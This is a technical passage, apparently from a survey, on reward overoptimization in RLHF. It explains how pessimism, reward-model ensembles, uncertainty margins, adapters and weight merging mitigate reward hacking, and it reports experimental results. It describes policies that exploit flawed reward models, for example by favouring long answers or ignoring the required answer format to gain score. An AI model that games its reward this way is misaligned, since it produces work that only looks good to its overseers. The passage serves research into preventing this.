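All of these methods assume that a single reward explains every choice. But raters may prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. No reward can represent this cycle, but a preference function p(a, b) can, because it gives the probability that a beats b separately for each pair. The usual goal is then a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent.

Adding pessimism to this goal can backfire. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three responses. The data establish that the first always beats the second, but include no comparisons with the third. Suppose the policy gives the third response with probability q and the first otherwise. In the worst case, it wins with probability q/2 against an opponent that always gives the third response, and (1 − q)/2 against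 one that always gives the first. The smaller of these is largest at q = 1/2, so the pessimistic policy gives the third response half the time, even though nothing is known about it.

With rewards, pessimism gives an unseen response a low score and the policy avoids it. With preferences, the opponent can use that response too, and the policy has to guard against it. Gupta and colleagues therefore restrict the opponent to policies that the data cover well. The learned policy then beats any such policy with probability at least

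1/2 − 2√(Cε),

where C limits how poorly the data may cover the opponent, and ε is the largest average disagreement on the data between compatible preference functions. With C = 4, a guaranteed win rate of 46% requires ε = 0.0001.

Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable. Huang and colleagues constructed two problems with general preferences in which the data cover a best policy well (the largest probability ratio is 2). Every method falls short by at least 1/8 on one of the two problems, no matter how many comparisons it has, because it also needs information about possible opponents.

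The exact solution still requires a search over a confidence set. The practical method, P3O, replaces that search with alternating updates of the policy and an adversarial preference function. A simpler version, PRPO, uses rewards. Gupta and colleagues tested both on summarisation and on training a helpful assistant, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge. Over 20,000 training steps, neither method showed the decline typical of overoptimization, and both reached higher win rates than DPO and REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm. DPO and REINFORCE needed a strong KL penalty to avoid reward hacking, which limited their improvement. A method with a preference function but no pessimism had a similar win rate on the assistant task, but its responses were much longer.

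### Choosing among n responses

The chi-squared penalty can also guide best-of-n selection. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies selection with a fixed reward model whose mean squared error on the reference policy's responses is ε².

A small average error gives little protection when n is large. Suppose that every response has a true reward of 0.5 and a score of 0.5, except for one flawed response with a true reward of 0 and a score of 1. If the reference policy gives the flawed response once in 1,000 times, ε² is 0.001. Best-of-n picks the flawed response whenever it appears among the n samples, which happens 1% of the time for n = 10, 63% for n = 1,000 and more than 99.9% for n = 10,000.

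Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-n can be close to optimal if n is well chosen and the best policy gives no response a probability much higher than the reference policy does. If only the average ratio of these probabilities, C(π*), is small, best-of-n can do worse. They also proved that in the worst case no selection method can reduce the loss below √(C(π*) · ε²)/4, even with unlimited computation.

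Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches this limit up to a constant. It aims for the policy that is best under the chi-squared penalty, which multiplies each response's reference probability by

max(0, (score − λ) / β),

where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. The algorithm draws n responses, uses their scores to estimate λ, and accepts responses by rejection sampling with probabilities proportional to this factor. In the example with the flawed response, the factor for that response is about 6 at β = 0.1, so the algorithm returns it about 0.6% of the time. Drawing more responses brings the output closer to this target without moving the target itself, so a larger n does not cause further overoptimization.

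Here too, an assumption about average error replaces the confidence set. The best β depends on ε² and C(π*), which are usually unknown. If β is too small, the algorithm still relies too heavily on high scores.

Huang and colleagues tested the method with several language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a general-purpose reward model to choose the answers. As n increased, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell, while its reward-model scores kept rising. With InferenceTimePessimism, the scores levelled off and accuracy did not fall. In some other tests, it was also more accurate than best-of-n at its best value of n. The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead penalises responses that look unfamiliar.

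## How are the scores of several reward models turned into one cautious score?

The methods in the previous section make a policy cautious without calculating how uncertain any one score is. A more direct approach is to train several reward models for the same task and lower a response's score when the models score it differently. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty measures for reward models, describes such ensembles as the main method in RLHF.

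### Why the ellipsoid is out of reach

The linear theory's ellipsoid requires fixed features. Zhu and colleagues left only d weights unknown, so the matrix that records what raters compared has d² entries. With the 4,096 features in the experiment by Li and colleagues, that is about 17 million numbers, which fit easily in memory. Training a whole network changes the features as well as the weights, so the closest equivalent of the matrix is the Hessian, which contains the second derivative of the loss for every pair of parameters. For a reward model with 44 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, the Hessian has nearly 2 quadrillion entries.

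Researchers therefore usually compute it only for part of the network, such as the last layer, as *RewardUQ* notes. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage*, considered a simpler set, a ball of fixed radius around all the reward model's parameters. This needs no Hessian but does need a separate gradient for each response. They ran out of memory even with fairly small models, so they also used only the last layer.

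More memory would not fully solve the problem, because the linear theory's margin relies on the curvature around a single best fit. A network's loss can have many minima, and the curvature at one minimum does not limit how far away the true reward function can be. FREEHAND's confidence set avoids this difficulty but is intractable to search.

An ensemble is a small sample from something like FREEHAND's set. Each model fits the comparisons about equally well, but random choices in training, such as the starting values and data order, lead to different functions. The models' scores should agree where many comparisons constrain them, but can diverge elsewhere.

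Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) observed this pattern in *Helping or Herding?* when they trained 25 reward models of each size on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. The largest models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two of these models differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, they picked the same summary out of 16 only 57% of the time.

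### Five scores and five rules

Suppose five reward models score two responses to the same prompt. Response X gets 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, and response Y gets 4.0, 3.5, 3.0, 0.5 and 1.5. The first three models score Y well above X, and the other two score it below X.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum ("worst-case optimization"), and the mean minus λ times the variance ("uncertainty-weighted optimization"). Eisenstein and colleagues added the median and the mean minus the standard deviation.

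| Rule | Score of X | Score of Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.5 | Y |
| Median | 2.0 | 3.0 | Y |
| Minimum | 1.9 | 0.5 | X |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 1.94 | 1.20 | X |
| Mean minus λ × variance, λ = 0.5 | 1.998 | 1.65 | X |

The variances are 0.004 for X and 1.7 for Y. (They divide the sum of squared deviations by five, as Coste and colleagues do.)

Taking the mean of the models' scores reduces errors that differ from model to model, but it is not pessimistic. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved that a policy trained on the mean of k models approaches the performance of one trained on the average reward of all the models the training procedure could produce, with the gap shrinking as 1/√k. That average is the right target only if the models' errors cancel out.

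The median protects against a single extreme score, high or low, but it isn't necessarily cautious. For Y, it's higher than the mean because it doesn't depend on how low the two low scores are.

The variance penalty picks X if λ is above about 0.3 and Y otherwise. Its choice also depends on the scale of the scores. If all ten scores were halved, the rule with λ = 0.5 would pick Y, by 1.04 to 1.00, because halving the scores halves their mean but quarters their variance. The other four rules would make the same choices.

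### Why none of them is a true confidence bound

The mean minus the standard deviation looks most like an LCB, since it subtracts a margin proportional to the size of a typical error. *RewardUQ* defines its lower bounds this way, with an adjustable multiplier on the standard deviation. A variance penalty nearly vanishes when disagreement is small, because cutting the standard deviation to a tenth cuts the variance to a hundredth. At λ = 0.5, the variance penalty is as large as the usual 1.645 standard deviations of a 95% bound only once the standard deviation reaches about 3.3. For Y, subtracting 1.645 standard deviations would give 0.36, far below the 1.65 in the table.

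If each model were equally likely to score a response too high or too low, independently of the others, all five would be too high only once in 32 times. Under this strong assumption, the minimum would be a 97% lower confidence bound. PEPO's guarantee uses similar reasoning, but PEPO trains each policy on separate comparisons. When models are trained on the same comparisons, noise in the labels can make all of them score a response too high. The minimum also becomes more cautious as the ensemble grows. For normally distributed scores, it is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean with five models and 1.97 with 25.

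The minimum can be more optimistic or more pessimistic than FREEHAND's worst case. A handful of models can easily miss the worst function in the set, which makes the minimum too optimistic. But the minimum can also come from a different model on each prompt, which makes it more pessimistic than FREEHAND, which uses one reward function for all prompts.

More seriously, disagreement between training runs need not reflect how few comparisons there are, because a different seed changes how training proceeds but not which comparisons raters made. In the earlier example where C beat B in 3 of 4 comparisons, the estimated advantage was 1.099 and the lower bound was −0.80. If five models each fitted a separate reward for every response to these comparisons, all five would arrive at 1.099, because the fit has a unique solution. Their disagreement would be zero, so all five rules would pick C, as the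 greedy policy does.

Some researchers train each model on a different random resample of the comparisons. Coste and colleagues instead trained every model on the full dataset, because reward models trained on less data are less accurate.

Neural networks trained on the same data can fit it in different ways, so their scores differ, but theory does not tie the size of the differences to the true uncertainty. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) studies extremely wide networks, whose behaviour is simple enough to compare with exact Bayesian inference. The predictions of an ordinary ensemble of these networks, trained with squared error, do not correspond to a Bayesian posterior, the distribution of functions that remain plausible given the data. Adding a different fixed random function to each network restores this correspondence and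 makes the ensemble more cautious. Reward models use a different loss, so the result doesn't apply to them directly, but it is a reason not to treat the standard deviation of an ensemble's scores as a calibrated margin.

### Each model's zero point has to be fixed first

Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so the scores for a prompt can all be shifted by a different constant in each model. Differences in these constants carry no information about which response is better, but they can change which response the cautious rules select.

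Suppose that for this prompt, model 4 had scored both responses 2 higher and model 5 had scored both 1 higher.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, original | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.998 |
| Y, original | 4.0, 3.5, 3.0, 0.5, 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.65 |
| X, shifted | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 4.0, 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.28 |
| Y, shifted | 4.0, 3.5, 3.0, 2.5, 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.93 |

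Models 4 and 5 still score X above Y by the same amounts, but Y now scores higher than X under the minimum and the variance penalty. The ranking by mean score does not change, because the constants raise the mean scores of X and Y equally.

Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constants during training by adding a small penalty on the square of r(winner) + r(loser), which pulls the two scores in each comparison towards opposite sides of zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty because arbitrary constants can inflate the standard deviation, and calls it a crucial step that researchers often overlook.

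Putting each model's scores on a common scale over the whole dataset is not enough, because a model can have the right average and still score every response too high on one prompt and too low on another. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that expected disagreement is the sum of two parts, one from these per-prompt offsets and one from errors about individual responses. Only the second part matters for choosing between responses to the same prompt.

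Another solution, as in the linear theory, is to subtract each model's score for a baseline response from its other scores, which cancels the constants. With X as the baseline, the five models give Y advantages of 2.0, 1.4, 1.1, −1.5 and −0.5. The minimum is −1.5, so the rule keeps X. With Y as the baseline, the lowest advantage of X is −2.0, so the rule keeps Y. The result therefore depends on which response is the baseline.

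### One formula behind three of the rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty are all special or approximate cases of a single formula. They treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with a probability distribution p. For an ensemble of k models, p assigns probability 1/k to each model's score.

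An adversary may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, at a cost of β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The cautious score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

r̃ = min over Q of E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p).

To find the minimum, let C = E_p[exp(−r/β)] and define

Q*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / C,

which is p with more weight on low rewards. Writing out the definition of the KL divergence shows that, for every Q,

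E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log C.

Only the first term on the right depends on Q. It is never negative, and it is zero when Q equals Q*, so

r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the expectation is exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), which gives

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β).

This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions, the penalty is an approximation that ignores skew and heavy tails. As β grows, r̃ approaches the mean because the adversary can change less, and as β approaches zero, r̃ approaches the lowest score. For k models, r̃ is at most β log k above the lowest score.

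The table applies both formulas to the example.

| β | X, exact | Y, exact | Y, normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.000 | 2.414 | 2.415 |
| 1 | 1.998 | 1.684 | 1.650 |
| 0.1 | 1.980 | 0.661 | −6.000 |

The exact rule switches from Y to X when β falls below about 1.7. At β = 0.1 the approximation gives Y a score of −6, although no model scored it below 0.5. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the models' scores could justify such a value.

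The formula also shows how each rule affects the policy. For Y at β = 1, the five models' reweighting factors, exp(r/β), range from 1.6 to 54.6. Training on the mean score uses their geometric mean, 12.2, while training on r̃ uses their harmonic mean, 5.4, which depends mostly on the smaller factors. For X, both means are about 7.4.

The combined score can also be optimistic. If exp(r/β) represents the probability that a response is optimal, averaging over the uncertainty gives +β log E_p[exp(r/β)], which corresponds to the arithmetic mean of the factors. This raises the scores of uncertain responses, and Y's score becomes 3.13 at β = 1. The caution therefore comes from assuming an adversary, not from the mathematics alone.

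Hahami and colleagues recommend λ = 1/(2β), with β equal to the weight of the policy's KL penalty, which leaves nothing to tune. They link the two weights only for simplicity and acknowledge that the KL weight limits how far the policy can move, while the other sets how wrong the reward might be. At a KL weight of 0.01, their recommendation would give λ = 50, and Y would score −82.5. Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.5 with that KL weight. Hahami and colleagues did not test their recommendation in training.

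Small ensembles also estimate the variance of the scores poorly. With five models and normally distributed scores, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71% of the true value. Reducing that to 10% would take about 200 models.

### The first tests on language models

Coste and colleagues were the first to study whether ensembles reduce overoptimization in RLHF fine-tuning of language models. They adapted Gao and colleagues' experiment to open Pythia models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences served as the gold model.

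The fine-tuned policy wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better one. In one version of the dataset, Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They then trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed, which determined the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data.

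The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With the 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average result from using each of the five models alone. Taking the minimum score or penalizing variance produced no overoptimization, but taking the mean produced some when the labels were noisy.

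In PPO training without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 to these methods eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, 20 times as large, which held the policy back considerably.

Much of the improvement came simply from using several models, and how much the cautious rules added depended on the optimisation method. Coste and colleagues also measured how often the gold model preferred responses optimised against the ensemble to those optimised against a single reward model. These are the results with noisy labels.

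| Method | Reward model size | Mean | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

With best-of-n, the variance penalty added between 0.4 and 3.6 percentage points. With PPO, it added 7 or 8 points, though the PPO results varied by about 3 points depending on which single model was the opponent. This may be because PPO moves the policy much further from its starting point, where one badly wrong model can do more harm.

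Measurements of disagreement during PPO training support this. With noisy labels, the variance between the models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean score, but only about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. The policy trained on the mean had moved towards responses that some models scored much higher than other models did.

Using four models instead of three improved results noticeably, but adding a fifth helped little. The results also held with 35% of the labels reversed and when PPO ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000. Choosing a single reward model by its validation loss could not replace the ensemble, because the model with the worst loss did not lead to overoptimization, while some with better losses did.

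A high gold score did not guarantee a good answer. When Coste and colleagues asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on one reward model kept repeating that Seattle–Tacoma was a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty wrote a more readable answer, but placed the airport 70 miles east of the city when it is about 14 miles south.

### What later experiments confirmed and limited

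*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall of the gold score with another family of open models, using a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. An ensemble of three reward models and a single model with three output layers reached similar gold scores. The single model needs fewer computing resources than the ensemble, and it improved on ordinary PPO.

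Eisenstein and colleagues reached more negative conclusions using human comparisons instead of labels from a gold model. They trained each policy roughly to convergence at every KL weight, so that slow training would not be mistaken for resistance to overoptimization. They evaluated the results with a larger reward model trained on the same human data. The table shows how often responses chosen by best-of-n beat those of the starting policy, for five 3-billion-parameter reward models that differ only in fine-tuning seed.

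| Rule | Reddit summaries, n = 64 | Helpful assistant, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Median | 86.7% | 79.0% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 78.8% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |

Every ensemble did better than a single model. The cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only with smaller reward models on the summarisation task, where the models' scores may have been noisier.

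In reinforcement learning, cautious scoring did not prevent overoptimization when the KL penalty was weak. With the smallest reward models on the assistant task, lowering the KL weight from 0.05 to 0.025 reduced the judge's score from 1.03 to −0.35 for a single model, from 1.50 to 0.04 for the ensemble mean, and from 1.59 to 0.24 for the mean minus the standard deviation. Ensembles whose members also differed in pretraining resisted overoptimization better, but their members still shared some errors.

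Pessimism can also make the trained policy worse. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) trained a policy against the worst reward within a fixed distance of a single reward model's scores. The policy's gold score peaked at 0.79, compared with 1.20 for PPO and 1.27 for GRPO, a related algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt. The fixed distance may explain this, because it allows the same total error on every prompt, however many comparisons support the scores, whereas an ensemble's penalty varies with how much its reward models disagree.

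When Wang and colleagues instead minimised the worst-case loss relative to the best policy under the same altered reward, the gold score peaked at 1.43. This kind of rule was not cautious in the earlier example with A, B and C, where it chose the poorly sampled option.

An ensemble also takes a lot of computation, since every model must be trained and then score every response during reinforcement learning. Ono and colleagues compared the variance penalty with a method that uses one reward model and reduces the influence of responses whose scores are fragile. In most of their tests on summarisation and instruction following, the policy trained with the single model had the higher win rate.

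## Can a single reward model report its own uncertainty?

An ordinary reward model returns a single number, which doesn't show how many comparisons support it. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, measured how much longer it takes to use an ensemble instead, with a reward model of 1.1 billion parameters. Training four copies took about four hours, compared with one hour for a single model, and scoring a batch of responses took 1,544 milliseconds instead of 382. Memory is also limited, so researchers often have to choose between several small reward models and one large one, and larger models resist overoptimization better.

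The substitutes that take less compute measure either distance from the training data or spread among fitted models. Distance is large wherever the data contain nothing similar, but it does not show whether the reward model's score is wrong. Spread can be small even far from the training data if all the fitted models extrapolate in the same way.

### Treating the last layer as fixed features

The linear theory's fixed features can come from a trained reward model's last-layer embedding e(x, y), the list of numbers that a weight vector θ̂ turns into a score. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, argue that most of the uncertainty lies in θ̂. The embedding draws on pretraining with enormous amounts of text, whereas θ̂ comes only from the comparisons. Their margin for a response is

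U(x, y) = b · √(e(x, y)ᵀ M⁻¹ e(x, y)), where M = λI + Σ e eᵀ.

The sum includes every response in the preference data, preferred or rejected. M needs to be inverted only once, so computing each margin takes little more than a matrix–vector product.

The margin measures distance from the training data, growing as a response's embedding moves in directions that were rare among the training responses. However, an unusual response can still have an embedding similar to those from training, and therefore a small margin, if the embedding doesn't capture what is unusual about it.

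M also differs from the matrix in the linear theory, which sums over differences between compared responses. A feature that both responses in a pair share adds to M, although comparing them gives no information about its weight. In the earlier example with four responses, nearly all the comparisons were between a1 and a2, which share the first feature. With 1,000 comparisons, the square root in the formula is about 0.03 for a2. It would be 1 if M were computed from differences, because only one comparison tested the first weight. A larger b could make up for this, but b would have to grow as √n.

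Zhang and colleagues derive the margin for infinitely wide networks and leave out an additional constant error. They also choose b² by trying 1, 5, 10 and 15, so the margin has no known confidence level.

Their training method, adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO), looks for the worst output weights within the ellipsoid. Let g be the policy's average embedding minus the average embedding of some reference responses, such as the ones raters preferred. The objective is then

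θ̂ · g − b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

This is Zhu and colleagues' lower bound with the reference responses as the baseline, except for the KL penalty and the different matrix. As in the linear theory, one margin for the whole policy is less conservative than a separate margin for each response.

Zhang and colleagues first tested the margin with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and a 13-billion-parameter gold model. They trained a policy without a KL penalty and compared the margin with the gap between the proxy and gold scores during training. The correlation was 0.98 on an assistant task and 0.99 on Reddit summaries. Disagreement among three 7-billion-parameter models had correlations of 0.98 and 0.91 with the gap. For three 3-billion-parameter models, a fairer comparison because their total size is closer to that of the single model, the correlations were 0.79 and −0.59. Because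 the margin and the gap both tend to grow during training, these correlations are weak evidence of whether the margin can pick out the bad responses at any one stage.

They then trained reward models on human comparisons and judged the resulting policies on 200 assistant prompts and 100 Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each pair of responses in both orders, and three people decided the cases where it was inconsistent or declared a tie. The table shows how often AdvPO won and lost; the rest were ties.

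| Opponent | Assistant, won / lost | Summaries, won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31% / 20% | 75% / 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 36% / 25% | 55% / 39% |
| Last-layer margin for each response | 36% / 25% | 67% / 30% |
| Ensemble of three 3-billion models | 43% / 31% | 77% / 20% |
| Ensemble of three 7-billion models | 29% / 22% | 60% / 33% |
| Ensemble of five adapters | 66% / 19% | 84% / 16% |
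| AdvPO without reference responses | 37% / 31% | 74% / 17% |

AdvPO won more often than it lost against every opponent, but much of its advantage on summaries came from the reference responses. AdvPO without them lost to the full version by about as much as PPO did. Against PPO with the same reference responses, the full version led by 16 points on summaries, with a standard error of nearly 10. Its lead over the three large models on the assistant task was also too small to distinguish from noise.

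### Adapters and shared backbones

The five adapters in the table follow a method from Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a network's original weights W unchanged and adds a small correction:

W + BA,

where A has r rows, B has r columns, and r is much smaller than the width of the network. Several adapters can share one copy of W. For a 7-billion-parameter reward model, Zhai and colleagues trained only 1.25% of the parameters. This saves memory, but each response still has to pass through the network once per adapter.

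Adapters tend to agree too much. B starts at zero, so at first no adapter changes the network at all, and differences appear only where training pushes the adapters apart. Zhai and colleagues therefore reward diversity during training. They stack the A matrices of all the adapters into one tall matrix and maximise

nuclear norm / Frobenius norm,

which is the sum of its singular values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. For two adapters with r = 1 and rows of equal length, the ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and 1.41 if they are perpendicular.

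The method subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation of the adapters' scores. This standard deviation measures uncertainty less directly than it would in an ordinary ensemble. The training loss depends only on the adapters' mean score, so a single adapter doesn't have to fit the comparisons at all if the others compensate. The diversity term also separates the adapters' weights regardless of how many comparisons there are. A large standard deviation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that data are scarce.

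In the experiments, disagreement rose quickly early in training without the diversity term, and then no longer separated good responses from overoptimised ones. With the term, disagreement rose gradually. On summaries, training on the mean score led to clear overoptimisation, and subtracting the standard deviation eliminated it. The penalised policy had a lower proxy score but a higher gold score than the policy trained on the mean.

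Zhai and colleagues also explain why a KL penalty may not be enough. During training, the policy sometimes samples a poor response to which it gives a lower probability than the reference policy does. log(π/π_ref) is then negative, so the KL term raises the response's reward. They acknowledge that their own penalty can be too conservative towards good responses that differ slightly from the training data.

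Sharing the whole network and training only separate output layers, or heads, takes even less computation, since each response passes through the network once. If the shared network is frozen and the heads are linear, gradient training changes a head's weights only in directions in which compared responses differed. In all other directions, each head keeps its random starting weights, so the heads disagree about responses that differ in ways no comparison tested. But fully trained heads agree on any direction that was tested, whether by four comparisons or four thousand, so their disagreement doesn't show where data is scarce.

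The three-headed model from the previous section did about as well as three separate models. But Fu and Xue report that *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) found adapters more effective against reward hacking than linear heads.

### Merging the models into one

Another way to avoid the cost of scoring with several models is to average their weights. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained network and use

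θ_merged = (θ_1 + … + θ_k) / k

as a single reward model. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense. It works here because fine-tuned models that share their pretraining are linearly mode connected, which means that models on the straight line between them also perform well. In summarisation experiments, a policy trained with the merged model had a win rate of 79.4% against one trained with a single reward model, as Ramé and colleagues report.

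Merging gives no uncertainty estimate because it leaves only one score. For linear reward models on shared features, that score is exactly the mean of the separate scores, and for neural networks it is at best close to the mean. In the earlier example, five models gave response Y scores between 0.5 and 4.0. If those models were linear, merging them would give 2.5, the same as if all five had scored it 2.5. Like taking the ensemble mean, merging is robust because it shrinks the errors that differ from model to model. Montti, in Search Engine Journal, quotes the paper's statement that the method does not remove every bias in the preference data.

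Fu and Xue create the variety inside one network instead. They copy each feed-forward layer of a fine-tuned model eight times. One copy, the shared expert, processes every token with a fixed weight of 0.75. A router sends each token to two, four or six of the other seven, which divide the remaining 0.25. After training on comparisons, they merge the eight copies of each layer into one, using 1,000 comparisons to choose the weights of the seven routed copies. Training took about two hours instead of one, but the merged model scored responses as fast as an ordinary reward model.

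With six active routed experts, the resulting policy won more comparisons than it lost against policies trained with four-model ensembles, as judged by GPT-4.1 nano: 22% to 18% against the ensemble mean, 28% to 12% against the minimum, and 24% to 14% against the variance penalty. With four active experts, it lost to the ensemble mean slightly more often than it won. The gold score still fell after its peak, but it stayed well above the score with an ordinary reward model.

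These reward models were weak, which limits what the comparison can show. On a standard set of human helpfulness comparisons, the ordinary reward model was right 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and the best merged model was right 57.6% of the time. The gold model was also trained on the same preference data as the models it was used to evaluate, so it could share their biases.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

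The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* measures distance with a second, smaller network. This predictor learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features, taken from its tenth layer, on a set of typical responses. On unfamiliar responses its predictions should be worse, so the score used for best-of-n is

r(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²,

where T gives the reward model's features and P the predictor's. In online reinforcement learning, a similar prediction error serves as a bonus that encourages exploration.

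The paper compares caution with plain best-of-n in a simplified setting, where responses are normally distributed vectors and rewards are linear. The reward model is correct about some directions, but it also rewards others that have no effect on true quality. Let ρ be the standard deviation of this false reward divided by that of the true reward. Plain best-of-n then obtains a fraction

1 / √(1 + ρ²)

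of the best true reward available among the n responses. For ρ = 1, this is 71% at every n. The best available reward grows roughly as √(2 log n), so the shortfall grows too. With a large enough penalty on the false directions, the shortfall instead stays below a limit that does not depend on n.

The advantage may appear only at enormous n. With 100 false directions of equal variance, ρ = 1, and the smallest λ the proof allows, a normal approximation gives the cautious rule about 63% of the available reward at ordinary values of n, which is less than plain best-of-n obtains. At these values of n, the penalty's random variation between responses adds more noise than the penalty removes. Plain best-of-n also never gets worse as n increases in this setting, so the theorem does not describe the decline seen in practice.

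The experiments did show a decline. A 3-billion-parameter language model wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and a small open reward model scored them. The predictor learned only from the language model's answers to training questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The other two sets contain harder mathematics and varied reasoning tasks. The table gives the accuracy of the selected answers at the best n and at n = 512.

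| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked best, so the penalty did more than correct uncertain scores. Formatting is part of the explanation, because the questions required the final answer in a set form. The reward model often gave higher scores to long answers that ignored this form, while the predictor favoured answers that followed it. A task in which the best response is unusual would be a harder test.

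A predictor that is too accurate can hurt performance. A larger one reproduced the features with about half the error, but final accuracy on GSM8K fell from 82.2% to 80.2% because it also predicted the features of unfamiliar responses well. The choice of features mattered more. Final accuracy was at most 74.9% when the features came from a random network instead of the reward model. However, the theorem is about random target networks, not the reward model features that worked better.

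The predictor is trained on the policy's own responses, so its error measures how far a response is from the policy's usual output, not from the responses raters compared. If the reward model was not trained on responses like the policy's typical ones, its scores for them are unreliable, but the penalty is still small. Like the chi-squared penalty, the method is safest when the policy's typical responses resemble those in the preference data.

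### Reward models that output a distribution

A reward model can also return a distribution of possible rewards for each response. Hahami and colleagues describe several versions. Dorka (2024) uses quantile regression to estimate the values that the reward falls below with given probabilities, and trains the policy on the lower ones. Sun and colleagues (2025) extend the Bradley–Terry model to give a reward distribution for each prompt and response, and penalise the policy when that distribution is wide.

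A wide distribution can mean that raters disagree or that there are few comparisons, and the two need different treatment. In the example where C beat B in 3 of 4 comparisons, the standard error of C's advantage was 1.15. If C had won 300 of 400, it would have been 0.12. C wins 75% of the comparisons in both cases, so a network trained only to predict the spread of raters' choices would learn the same distribution from each. Far from the data, the network has to extrapolate the spread just as it extrapolates the average, so the spread won't necessarily widen there.

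Bayesian last-layer methods avoid this problem by keeping a distribution over the output weights, given the comparisons. The reward of each response is then normally distributed, and its variance shrinks as comparisons accumulate in the relevant directions. This variance measures distance in much the same way as the last-layer margin, so it can miss the same strange responses. Zhang and colleagues tried a related method, a Gaussian process on the embeddings of 2,000 training examples. On the assistant task, it worked about as well as their own margin. On summaries, it raised a false alarm, because its uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500 while the proxy and gold scores still agreed.

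Hahami and colleagues warn that the variance is useful only if it reflects real gaps in knowledge. The usual training labels make this harder because a comparison that raters found almost even gets the same label as an obvious one. The researchers suggest recording how confident each rater was and training with the Brier score, the squared error of a predicted probability.

### Which methods have faced each other?

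How well adapters perform depends heavily on the evaluation method. They did well in experiments by Zhai and colleagues, which scored responses with a gold reward model, but were the weakest of the methods compared with AdvPO in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, which used GPT-4 and human judges.

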